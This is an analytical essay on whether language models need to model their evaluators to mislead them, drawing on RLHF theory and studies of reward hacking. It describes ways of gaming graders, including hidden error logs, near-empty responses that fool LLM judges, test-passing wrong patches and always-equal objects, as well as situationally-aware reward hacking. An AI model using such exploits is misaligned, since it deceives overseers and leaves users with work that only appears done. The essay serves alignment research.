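# Do AI models need to know what their evaluators cannot check in order to mislead them?

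## Raters, reward models and unit tests, and what knowing their limits could mean

Large language models learn in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. The pretrained model can continue a passage but answers questions unreliably, so developers train it further on some measure of how good its answers are. The measure may come from a person who compares two answers, from a second model that imitates such comparisons, or from automatic tests that run a program written by the model being trained. An evaluator is whatever scores the model's output, and a rater is a human evaluator.

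Evaluators sometimes give a wrong answer that looks right the same credit as a right one. Because training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent, it can produce a model whose wrong answers are unusually convincing. The model may have worked out what its evaluator cannot check and exploited it. Convincing errors might also arise through selection alone, as a moth can match the bark it rests on without knowing anything about birds. Telling which explanation fits language models requires knowing how evaluators' verdicts enter training and what it would mean for a model to "know" an evaluator's limits.

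### How approval becomes a training signal

The standard method with human evaluators is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes in three steps. Developers first train the pretrained model on example answers until it responds to questions instead of continuing them. They then show raters several answers to the same question, record which one the raters prefer, and train a reward model on these choices. The reward model is usually a copy of the same language model, adapted to take in a text and return a single number. Finally, they sample new answers from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives every possible output a probability.

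Most reward models rest on a simple statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

and fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the scores matters; a lead of 1 corresponds to a preference about 73 per cent of the time. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. As Lambert, in *Preference Data*, points out, the preferred answer is often not a correct one, only better than the alternative on display, and raters sometimes compare two answers that are both wrong. From such a pair the reward model can learn only what makes one wrong answer more acceptable than another.

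Raters judge the answers that developers collect for the second step. In the last step, the policy produces a great many answers that no person reads, and the reward model scores them instead. Lambert calls this score at best a proxy for the real objective and warns that policies tend to over-optimise it, which is why developers usually penalise a policy for drifting too far from its starting point.

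For tasks that a machine can check, developers can drop the reward model. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives the example of a Python function that should return the nth Fibonacci number. Three unit tests (short checks that run the program on a known input and compare the result with the expected one) confirm that it returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. If all three pass, the reward is 1, otherwise 0, though some set-ups give partial credit. The rest of the procedure is much the same as in RLHF. But a function that returns 55 when n is 10 and otherwise returns n itself would also pass all three tests, even though it is wrong at n = 2.

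Lambert regards policies as robust to over-optimisation in such domains, but *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, write deliberately wrong patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software, and ran the patches against each task's own tests. At least one wrong patch passed in 14 of the 49 tasks, and in 4 of 16 usable tasks sampled from R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training. These samples are small, and all 14 weak SWE-bench tasks came from two software projects, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different. The audit also shows only that a passing wrong patch exists, not that a policy would find one during training. If a policy does find one, the error will not average out, because the same test suite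 accepts the same wrong program every time, as Zhang (2026) notes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*.

### Correctness, human approval and the training signal

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three rewards that are easily confused in discussions of RLHF. Correctness (R*) is what developers want. Human approval (R^human) is an individual rater's judgment under ordinary constraints. The training signal (R^train) is the cheap automatic substitute that developers optimise the policy against. In the paper's two tasks, these rewards took the following forms.

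| | Questions about a long passage | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The answer matches the one chosen by 3 to 5 people without a time limit | The program passes all the dataset's unit tests, 34 on average |
| Human approval | A rater, after at most 3 minutes, is more than 50% confident that the answer is right | A rater, after at most 10 minutes, is more than 50% confident that the program is right |
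| Training signal | The score of a reward model fitted to human judgements | 1 if the program passes the two simplest tests, otherwise 0 |

The two-test rule is a fairly good imitation of a human evaluator. Wen and colleagues found that it correlated with their raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one rater's verdicts and another's. Correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49, so the two easy tests predicted them better than correctness did.

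Human approval and the training signal can differ even when one imitates the other, because a policy can earn a high training signal with outputs that no reader would accept. Wen and colleagues cite a summariser, trained on an automatic score, that produced barely readable text. That is reward hacking, scoring well on the proxy reward while failing the true one, but it doesn't mislead anyone who reads the output. To mislead people, a policy has to exploit a weakness that the automatic signal and the human rater share.

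### The false positive rate

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts as correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and a rater accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. The false positive rate is 12 out of 40, or 30 per cent. Suppose that after training the model still gets 60 right and the rater still accepts 54 of them, but now accepts 20 of the 40 wrong answers. The rater approves 74 answers instead of 66, and the false positive rate has risen to 50 per cent, although the model is no more accurate.

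A rise like that need not mean that any answer became more convincing. Training might instead have corrected 16 of the 28 errors that the rater used to catch. That leaves 24 wrong answers, of which the same 12 still get through, and the rate is again 50 per cent although the model has only improved. To exclude this, Wen and colleagues compute the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and their finding that RLHF raised it rests on that restricted comparison. (Anyone who looks up their definition will find a formula with the training signal where the wording has the human verdict. The figures come from people.)

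### Why evaluators miss errors

Most false positives have ordinary causes. The raters in the passage task had three minutes for each question, but the passages ran to about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which take roughly a quarter of an hour to read, so the raters could not read them in full. Other evaluators have no source text at all. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a question, look at two answers and pick one. The procedure does not give visitors a document they could use to check a quotation or a statistic.

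Raters can at least run the code when they evaluate programs. In a pilot study for the same experiments, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests for each program and avoided complicated inputs such as large integers. They would probably not notice that a program fails on large inputs if it works on small ones.

Raters also have preferences that have little to do with checking. Wen and colleagues collect earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when these are assertive, wordy or flatter the reader's own view. Lambert adds that an answer's opening tends to influence raters disproportionately (prefix bias) and that they like certain kinds of formatting. He notes that biases toward length and formatting are easier to detect and correct than sycophancy, which reflects something in the raters that their instructions rarely cover. A reward model trained on such choices tends to acquire the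 same preferences and apply them to every answer it scores.

### Four things that knowledge of the evaluator could mean

If a policy's wrong answers start getting past its evaluator more often, at least four states of the model could explain this, and the word "knows" does not distinguish between them.

1. Selection only. Nothing in the model concerns the evaluator, which has merely kept the outputs it scored highly. The cleanest case involves no training at all: sample sixteen programs from a fixed model, run two simple tests, and keep a program that passes. If that program is wrong, it is wrong in a way the tests miss, and the model is exactly what it was before.
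2. Absorbed approval features. Training has changed the model, which now favours whatever went with approval, such as neat handling of small inputs, a confident opening or a supporting statistic. It has learned these as ways of writing. It holds no separate information that an evaluator rewards them, much as people pick up an accent without a theory of who will like it.
3. Evaluator prediction. The model can predict what the evaluator will accept, and this information comes apart from its information about what is correct. Shown a wrong program that passes two weak tests, it would predict acceptance and also judge the program wrong.
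4. Prediction in use. The model chooses its output partly on the basis of that prediction, so that a different prediction would have led to a different output.

The boundary between absorbed features and evaluator prediction is the hardest to draw because a confident tone goes with acceptance, so information about tone is also information about acceptance. A reasonable way to tell them apart is to check whether the model's predictions change with the evaluator. Unlike a model that has only learned a confident style, a model that can predict acceptance should expect a given program to pass a two-test suite but fail a careful reviewer.

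Researchers have begun to measure these states separately. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) score a model on three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests in use will accept it, and reasoning about how to exploit a gap between the two. They hold that a model can use these abilities together for good or ill. A model that accurately predicts acceptance may use the prediction to write programs that satisfy both the tests and the task, so predicting what an evaluator will accept is not in itself a sign of misbehaviour.

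Prediction in use is close to what *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking, the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper notes that a model can reliably take high-reward actions without representing reward at all, so a high score cannot by itself establish reward-seeking. It also treats reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. The same model might rely on habits that please users in ordinary chat and reason about its grader on coding tasks that resemble its training, in which case the question of whether it needs to know its evaluators' limits to mislead them has no single answer, even for that one model.

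Knowing that an answer is wrong is easy to confuse with knowing what the evaluator can check. Beigi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sorting task. Early in training, the model returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so the test's comparison succeeds, and in its written reasoning it treats this as a proper solution. A hundred training steps later it submits the same trick for the same reward, but now acknowledges in its reasoning that it has sorted nothing and that the trick will pass the tests anyway. A model can also know that it is guessing without having any information on whether a rater would notice.

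A model's knowledge that it is in training is separate from its knowledge of what its graders cannot check. A model might predict very well what people find persuasive but have no idea whether anyone is scoring the conversation. Or it might recognise a training exercise from its format but not know what the hidden tests cover. Højmark and colleagues count reward models in training, scorers of tests and monitors of deployed models as graders, so a model can be reward-seeking in their sense long after training has ended.

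### Misleading with and without intent

Whether any of this amounts to deception depends on the definition. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, adapt one from William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki's work on animal signals. A signaller deceives when a receiver registers its signal and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is false. For an AI system, they suggest treating lower loss or higher reward in training as the benefit. They extend the definition to withheld signals. It also covers white lies, because it does not require the receiver to be worse off.

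This functional definition does not refer to what the signaller believes or intends. Kenton and colleagues prefer it because nobody has a reliable way to ascribe intent to current systems. Under this definition, a model misleads a rater when its output causes a false belief and training reinforces the model for causing it. The clause about benefit separates misleading from error, because training does not tend to make unrewarded false statements more common. Like the moth, a model can mislead in this sense without representing anything about its evaluator.

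To mislead intentionally, the signaller must also intend the receiver to hold a false belief. Of the four states above, this seems to require prediction in use, together with knowledge that the answer is wrong. A model that picks an answer because a rater will accept it, but believes the answer is correct, is seeking approval but not lying. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) offers a formal definition of deception, drawing on the philosophical literature, for agents that deceive to achieve their goals. In its experiments with language models, the goal is to be evaluated as truthful.

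The functional definition also fits Wen and colleagues' results awkwardly. The raters whose errors they counted judged the outputs after training had ended, so the raters' false beliefs earned the policy no reward. During training, the policy had earned its reward from an automatic stand-in for such raters, for the same kind of output. Kenton and colleagues mention that benefit could instead be defined by the objective inferred from a model's behaviour outside its training conditions. That would cover this case, but it would bring back a claim about what the model is pursuing, which the functional definition was meant to avoid.

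## Theory: how selection for approval produces misleading answers by itself

The simplest way to train on approval is to sample answers from the policy, show them to an evaluator, discard the ones it rejects and train the policy to imitate the rest. Let p(x) be the probability that the policy produces output x, and a(x) the probability that the evaluator approves it. If the imitation is perfect, the new policy is

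p'(x) = p(x) · a(x) / A

where A is the evaluator's average approval of the old policy's outputs. Dividing by A keeps the probabilities summing to one. An output becomes more common if the evaluator approves it more often than average, and rarer if less often.

Standard RLHF uses scores instead of verdicts, with much the same effect. It usually penalizes drift from the starting model in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. If p(x) is an output's probability before training, r(x) is the reward model's score for it, and λ is the strength of the penalty, the policy that best balances score and penalty has probabilities proportional to p(x) · e^(r(x)/λ). As with verdicts, training multiplies each output's old probability by a factor, which here grows with the score. A weaker penalty acts like more rounds of selection.

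### What reweighting does to wrong answers

The formula has no term for correctness, which affects training only through a(x). If one of two wrong answers to the same question looks better to the evaluator, it therefore becomes more common relative to the other. For example, if the evaluator accepts a convincing wrong answer 80 per cent of the time and a clumsy one 20 per cent of the time, the ratio of convincing to clumsy answers is multiplied by four after one round and by sixteen after two.

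The false positive rate, F, is the average of a(x) over wrong outputs. Since training multiplies each wrong output's share by a(x), the new average is the mean of a² divided by the mean of a, which works out as

F' = F + V/F

where V is the variance of a(x) among the wrong outputs. A variance is never negative. As long as the evaluator's standards stay fixed, then, the false positive rate can't fall, and it rises whenever some wrong outputs are more convincing than others. (Population geneticists have a similar result, in which natural selection raises average fitness in proportion to the variance in fitness.)

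The people a model might mislead are often not the evaluator that trained it. Let t(x) be the chance that the training signal accepts an output and h(x) the chance that a human rater does. The human false positive rate, H, then becomes

H' = H + C/T

where T is the training signal's own false positive rate and C is the covariance of h and t among wrong outputs. C is positive when the wrong answers that the signal accepts tend to be the ones that people accept too. Wen and colleagues expect this of RLHF, since reward models inherit their raters' weaknesses. If C is negative, training against the signal makes the remaining errors easier for people to spot.

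### A policy that can find the right answers

Suppose that 40 per cent of a policy's answers are correct, 50 per cent are obviously wrong and 10 per cent are plausibly wrong. The rater accepts 80 per cent of both the correct answers and the plausible errors, but only 20 per cent of the obvious errors. One round of selection multiplies each share by its acceptance rate, which gives 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32, 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08. Dividing each by their sum, 0.50, gives a new policy whose answers are 64 per cent correct, 20 per cent obviously wrong and 16 per cent plausibly wrong.

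| | Correct | Obviously wrong | Plausibly wrong | False positive rate | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 50% | 10% | 30% | 64% |
| After one round | 64% | 20% | 16% | 47% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 75% | 6% | 19% | 66% | 79% |
| After very many | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

After two rounds, the policy is right almost twice as often, and an answer that the rater accepts is more likely to be correct. Even the number of wrong answers that get past the rater falls slightly, from 18 in every 100 questions to 16. But the rater now catches 34 per cent of the errors, down from 70 per cent. More training cannot raise accuracy above 80 per cent, because the rater accepts correct and plausible wrong answers equally often, so selection leaves their ratio at four to one.

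Wen and colleagues restrict their comparison to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, but the rise in this example would remain. If the mix of answers is the same for every question, the rate on those questions also goes from 30 to 66 per cent. The restriction therefore does not help distinguish plain selection from a policy that has worked out what its rater misses.

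### A policy that cannot

Correctness rose in that example because the policy could produce the right answer to a given question and training could reinforce it. On a new question, the policy has to work out the answer. If it lacks the information to do so, the evaluator's past verdicts on other questions can't supply it. Training can then favour only kinds of answer that the policy can distinguish, each according to its average approval across all the questions the policy can't tell apart.

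Suppose a policy answers yes-or-no questions about a document it has not seen. Half the correct answers are yes, half are no, and the wording gives no hint. The policy gives either a bare answer or one with an invented supporting quotation. At the start, it adds a quotation 20 per cent of the time. The rater can look at part of the document. She accepts 60 per cent of correct bare answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. With a quotation, she accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 70 per cent of wrong ones. On average, she accepts 40 per cent of bare answers and 80 per cent of quoted ones.

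| | Answers with a quotation | Correct | Approved | False positive rate | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 50% | 48% | 30% | 69% |
| After one round | 33% | 50% | 53% | 37% | 66% |
| After two rounds | 50% | 50% | 60% | 45% | 63% |
| After three rounds | 67% | 50% | 67% | 53% | 60% |
| After very many | 100% | 50% | 80% | 70% | 56% |

This rater prefers right answers to wrong ones whether or not there is a quotation, but the policy can't act on that preference because it can't tell which answer is right. It can only change how it presents its answers, and the rater ends up trusting answers that deserve less trust. The number of wrong answers she accepts more than doubles, from 15 in every 100 questions to 35.

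Lack of skill has the same effect as lack of information, and real training will often mix the two examples, because the policy can learn to answer some questions but not others. Wen and colleagues' programming task looks more like the document example, since human raters' false positive rate rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent while correctness barely changed. One policy in the human-rater experiments was in nearly the same position as the policy in the document example, because its training stories had been cut off.

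Neither example gives the policy any information about the rater. The training procedure applies her approval rates from outside the policy. But the arithmetic determines only how often each kind of answer appears, and a network could reach those frequencies in more than one way, including by learning to predict the rater. Selection also can't amplify an answer that the policy never gives.

### When raters see only part of what happened

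The examples so far took the approval rates as given. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives them from what a rater can see and believes. In its model, an agent moves through a series of states, each with a true reward, and the return is the sum of these rewards. The rater sees only an observation of each state, such as a line in a log file, and different histories can produce the same log. From the log, the rater forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each history that could have produced it. The rater then compares two logs by the Bradley–Terry rule, using each log's expected return under the rater's belief instead of its actual return.

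Standard RLHF assumes that the rater has seen everything, so it assigns each history the return that a rater would expect from its log. Lang and colleagues show that if each state always produces the same observation and comparisons are unlimited, the optimal policy under RLHF maximises average *apparent* return, J_obs. Developers want the policy that maximises average true return, J.

Their main example is a software assistant that installs Nvidia's graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. It can try normally, which logs any error, or add an instruction that discards error messages. If the log ends after the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the failure. To illustrate their formulas with numbers, suppose that the drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation 10 and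 a failed one −5, and that hiding a failure subtracts a further 3. Suppose also that a rater who sees nothing about CUDA in the log puts the chance of a hidden failure at one in four.

| After installing the drivers | True return | Return the rater expects from the log |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error logged | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | −7 | −1 |
| The assistant stops | 1 | −1 |

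If the installation succeeds half the time, trying it with normal logging yields an average reward of 3.5, and the rater sees it as worth 3.5. Trying it with errors hidden yields only 2 on average, but the rater sees it as worth 5, so RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. RLHF would stop selecting that policy if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5 per cent. In general the threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding errors.

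Such failures come in two forms. The rater's overestimation error for a history is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which true return exceeds apparent return, or zero if it does not. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it raises both the average overestimation error and apparent return. It shows *overjustification* if it lowers both the average underestimation error and true return. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best is not the best, and the best policy is not among those that look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the best one.

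The proof is short. At most one of the two errors is above zero for any history, so overestimation minus underestimation always equals apparent return minus true return. Averaged over everything that a policy does, this becomes

E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the policy that is best, so its J_obs − J is larger. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must then be larger too, so E⁺ is higher, E⁻ is lower, or both. In the CUDA example, J_obs − J is 3 for the policy that hides errors and 0 for the one that logs them, and all of the difference comes from overestimation.

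Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it proving how much work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. This keeps the adviser better informed but leaves the student worse off. In their software example, the assistant prints a long log that the user doesn't want, because a sceptical user would otherwise doubt that a silent installation had worked. So a policy selected for approval may err by giving its rater too much information as well as too little.

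### Whether the proof needs a policy that knows its rater

The proof does not require the policy to know what the rater cannot check. A policy in this theory is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. The rater's belief affects only the reward, and the proof then compares averages. Lang and colleagues also ran the example with a simulated rater. They fitted a reward model to the rater's choices by logistic regression, then calculated the best action in each state with value iteration, a standard method that works backwards from later rewards. When the rater thought a hidden failure was as likely as not, the resulting policy hid errors, and the rater overestimated its return by 1.5 on average. The environment has seven states, and nothing in the calculation could represent a belief about the rater.

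One of their smaller examples suggests that RLHF doesn't even select for misleading the rater. An agent chooses between four options, A, B, C and D. The rater can't tell A from B, or C from D, and credits each with the average value of its pair. B is terrible, which lowers the apparent value of A, and choosing D occasionally leads to B by accident. RLHF therefore favours C. The rater undervalues that choice if D is worth less than C and overvalues it if D is worth more, but the agent chooses C for the same reason in both cases.

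The rater's knowledge of the policy matters much more. Lang and colleagues prove that if the rater knew the policy exactly, knew how the environment worked and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true return would be equal. For example, a rater who knew that the assistant always discarded error messages would know that a log without errors did not show success. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, which seems right because the policy changes throughout training. Developers can also try to build the rater's limited view into the learning algorithm. This produced the policy with the highest true return in three of the paper's four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the rater's choices did not contain enough information to identify what she wanted.

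The theorem describes the policy that would score highest, which actual training may never reach, and it assumes a rater who calculates expected returns, which people don't do. Lang and colleagues regard that assumption as generous to RLHF and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. Their policy also sees the full state, so it has information that the rater lacks, but it can have that information without any information about what the rater lacks. To mislead the rater in the CUDA example, the policy only needs to have received higher reward for one command than for another.

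### Systems that could hardly have modelled their evaluators

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes the best-known case, which predates language-model assistants. A simulated robot was trained to grasp objects using an early form of RLHF, in which people compared pairs of short video clips. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

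The robot was optimising a reward function fitted to judgements of flat images. Nothing in the procedure indicated that a camera or a person existed, and unlike a language model, the robot had not read anything. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the accompanying paper, reports that people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, so almost all of the robot's reward came from the fitted function. That function did contain information about what people would approve. The post describes its output for Atari games as the agent's prediction of a person's approval. Whether "the system" modelled its evaluator therefore depends on whether the reward function counts as part of it. The policy that moved the hand did not need such a model, because the reward function predicted approval during training.

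Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, went further and used no human judgement in the optimisation. They took photographs of, say, cats, and adjusted the pixels slightly until ten image-recognition networks classified them as dogs. Then they showed the photographs to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked them to choose between the two animals. People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals or on photographs with the same alteration turned upside down, although the second difference was only borderline for pictures of spiders and snakes. Turning the alteration over preserves its general appearance but breaks its relation to the picture, so lower image quality can't explain all the extra errors.

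In another test, neither available answer was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the answer the alteration aimed at more often than chance. This bias was clear when they answered quickly but not significant when they answered slowly, and the alterations generally didn't fool people with unlimited viewing time.

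In this experiment the optimiser changed pixels to fool neural networks and never received a human verdict. The effect on people must have come from weaknesses that the networks share with hurried human vision, which is the positive covariance in the earlier formula. Elsayed and colleagues did supply some knowledge of human vision, much as developers supply knowledge of raters when they train a reward model on human choices. They put a layer in front of each network that blurred the edges of the image roughly as the eye does, and in an informal check the effect looked weaker without it. The experiment is also quite different from a rater reading an argument for three minutes, and supports only the general point that errors optimised against one evaluator can carry over to another.

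In the third case, the evaluator was a language model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a policy on questions with known answers. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and replied yes or no. The training collapsed, with responses shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy began to write only openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge consistently marked as correct.

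Selection is enough to explain the collapse, although this policy, unlike the robot, was a language model and may have learned something about automated graders in pretraining. Many worked answers begin with "Solution", and a policy occasionally stops there. Suppose it does so once in a thousand responses, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of these empty responses but only 60 per cent of full attempts, because many full attempts are wrong. Each round of selection then multiplies the odds of the empty response by 1.5, and after 17 rounds it makes up about half of the policy's output. Zhao and colleagues first noticed the judge's weakness when their own training run failed, which makes it less likely that the policy had anticipated it.

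They then tested ten near-empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, on a range of judges. On grade-school arithmetic, the judge from the failed run accepted them 87.6 per cent of the time, but never when it saw only the response and the reference answer, without the question. This suggests that it hadn't really been comparing the two. Other judges had the same weakness to very different degrees. On the same problems, the original judge accepted the word "Solution" alone in 90.5 per cent of cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o in 40.1 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in 5.9 per cent. A human rater would presumably reject it every time, so a policy that collapses in this way has fooled its own judge without becoming better at misleading people.

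## Theory: what a representation of the evaluator adds, and how it could be detected

Selection can explain the collapse into "Solution" because a policy will sometimes stop after that word by accident. Other exploits are much less likely to arise by accident. For example, a program might check whether a test is running and, if so, return the expected value. Writing it takes several choices that make sense only together, and a policy with no information about tests would almost never make all of them. Training reinforces what the policy produces, so an exploit that never appears can't spread, however much reward it would have earned.

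### How rare an exploit can be before selection misses it

Suppose a policy produces some exploit once in a million outputs, and training samples 100,000 outputs. The chance that the exploit appears at all is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10 per cent. Now suppose that another policy reasons about what its evaluator checks, and that this leads it to try the exploit once in a hundred outputs. The same 100,000 samples then contain about 1,000 instances to reinforce.

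The reweighting formula does not show this difference because it uses exact probabilities. If the evaluator always accepts the exploit and accepts half of everything else, the formula doubles the exploit's odds in each round. The exploit would make up half of the policy's output after about 20 rounds if it started at one in a million, and after 7 if it started at one in a hundred. But if it started at one in a million, a first round of 100,000 samples would have about a 90% chance of not including it, and then that round could not double its odds.

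A larger run weakens the argument. Ten million samples would contain about ten instances of a one-in-a-million exploit, and selection could then make it more common. So the argument shows that some exploits are too rare for a run of a given size to find by chance, but not that misleading an evaluator requires a representation of it.

An exploit is also easier to find if parts of it are rewarded on their own. Suppose an exploit has six features, and the policy includes each of them independently in one output out of ten. All six occur together once in a million outputs. If the evaluator accepts only the full combination, the chance of finding it in 100,000 samples is about 10 per cent, as before. If each feature makes acceptance slightly more likely by itself, selection can make the features common one at a time, because each is present in about 10,000 of the samples. Persuasive writing probably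 improves feature by feature like this, since an invented statistic helps a little even without a confident opening. A program that tampers with its own tests usually fails unless every part is right, so the sampling argument should apply to it much more strongly.

A high starting rate doesn't prove that the policy has a representation of its evaluator, either. Programmers sometimes hard-code the expected answers to tests, and a policy that has read their code in pretraining may copy the practice without predicting anything about its evaluator. A policy may also need the representation only to discover an exploit, and after a thousand reinforced instances it may keep producing the exploit by habit.

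### Would training produce a policy that models its evaluator?

One reason to expect it is that training often treats people's judgements as the truth. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions, and people judge the predicted videos. Some actions, such as tampering with the camera, would produce a reassuring video even though the diamond was gone. The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on cases that people can judge with confidence.

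Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* puts the prediction model's information about the vault into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. If the labelers make no mistakes, both reporters give the same answers, so training does not favor either. If the labelers do make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies them.

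Better labels may not help. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool a colleague, and then label the result truthfully. These labels would penalise a reporter that simulates the colleague. But a reporter that simulates someone who has checked for every trick people could think of would still fit the labels, and would wrongly report that the diamond was safe if a trick relied on physics that nobody understands.

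Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. Their set-up also differs from RLHF in that the reporter itself has to reproduce human labels, so modelling the people who wrote them is a direct way to succeed. In RLHF, the reward model has to reproduce the labels, and the policy can score well without doing so.

Cotra (2022) argues in *Without specific countermeasures* that a capable enough policy would model its evaluators anyway. She imagines a model called Alex that can do scientific research on its own and learns from human feedback on many kinds of task. Alex would understand its raters' biases at least as well as a literature student understands how a professor's politics affect the marking. Because raters make systematic mistakes, telling them what they already believe would sometimes earn more reward than telling them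 the truth. Alex would then be "playing the training game", making its behaviour look as desirable as possible and knowingly disregarding its developers' intentions whenever these conflicted with reward. Honesty could at best earn as much reward as this strategy, and only if training contained no situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would earn more.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) expect reward hacking to change once a policy has situational awareness, which they define as the ability to apply general knowledge to its own circumstances, including knowledge of what its supervisors look for. Such a policy could behave well most of the time and exploit flaws only where it predicted that nobody would notice. Punishing the exploits that supervisors caught would then teach it which ones they miss. Ngo and colleagues call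 this *situationally-aware reward hacking*.

The sampling argument supports these predictions to some extent. A policy that looks for an opening in each new situation will try exploits that no fixed habit would produce, and training will reinforce the looking along with the exploits. But Cotra infers what training will produce from what would earn the most reward, and Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects that inference. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations lead to rewarded actions, and that these need not be about reward. Suppose an agent earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, in a room with blue walls. Turner asks why anyone should expect it to start choosing actions because they lead to reward, when nobody expects it to choose them because they lead to blue walls. He also points out that evolution selected for reproductive success without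 producing animals that pursue it as such.

Turner's thesis is mainly about the goals of trained agents. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward, and he allows that such an agent might have no explicit representation of reward. Conversely, a policy could predict its evaluator very well without valuing approval for its own sake. Turner says he hasn't analysed agents that start out as pretrained language models. These are the main case for the question of misleading evaluators, because such a model has been trained on text about graders, test suites and human raters before it receives its first reward.

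Paul Christiano objected in the comments that policies which choose actions they expect to be rewarded will tend to outperform policies which try to complete the task, so training should select them over time. Turner's defenders replied that agents don't explore everything and may settle on other goals first. Christiano thought this could protect the goal of completing the task only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. The evaluators in the earlier sections are far from meeting it. But the two kinds of policy earn different rewards only on outputs that exploit the mismatch between reward and task completion, so if neither produces such outputs, training can't select one over the other.

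If both kinds of policy exploit the mismatch, they may behave the same way in training. In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model for working out which patterns of thought would lead an AI system to act in ways that preserve those patterns through training. The follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives three possible answers. *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or influence after training, for its own sake. *Schemers* want that influence as a means to another long-term goal. *Kludges* pursue a collection of narrower aims that happened to earn reward, such as hard-coding test answers and flattering the user. All three would hack rewards whenever they could. The post also acknowledges that the behavioural selection model leaves out how an AI system's motives might change when it reflects on them, and that such reflection may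 turn out to be the main influence.

A kludge could do all this without representing its evaluator, so watching a policy in training is a poor way to find out whether the policy has such a representation. Changing something and comparing the results would be more informative. The arguments above suggest four tests of this kind, though selection alone could also produce a positive result on each.

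### Changing the evaluator

A policy that chooses its output by predicting the evaluator's verdict should change its behavior as soon as it learns that the evaluator has changed. Suppose a policy has learned to write programs that work on small inputs and fail on large ones, because both tests in its training used small inputs. Its developers then stop training it and tell it that a new test suite covers large inputs. If the policy predicts the verdict, it should start writing programs that handle large inputs, provided it is able to. If it has only learned a habit, its programs should keep failing on large inputs.

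The test works only if training has stopped. Cotra predicts that if developers brought in more thoughtful raters, Alex would start manipulating them. If training continued, a policy with no representation of any rater might seem to do the same, because selection would favour whatever the new raters missed.

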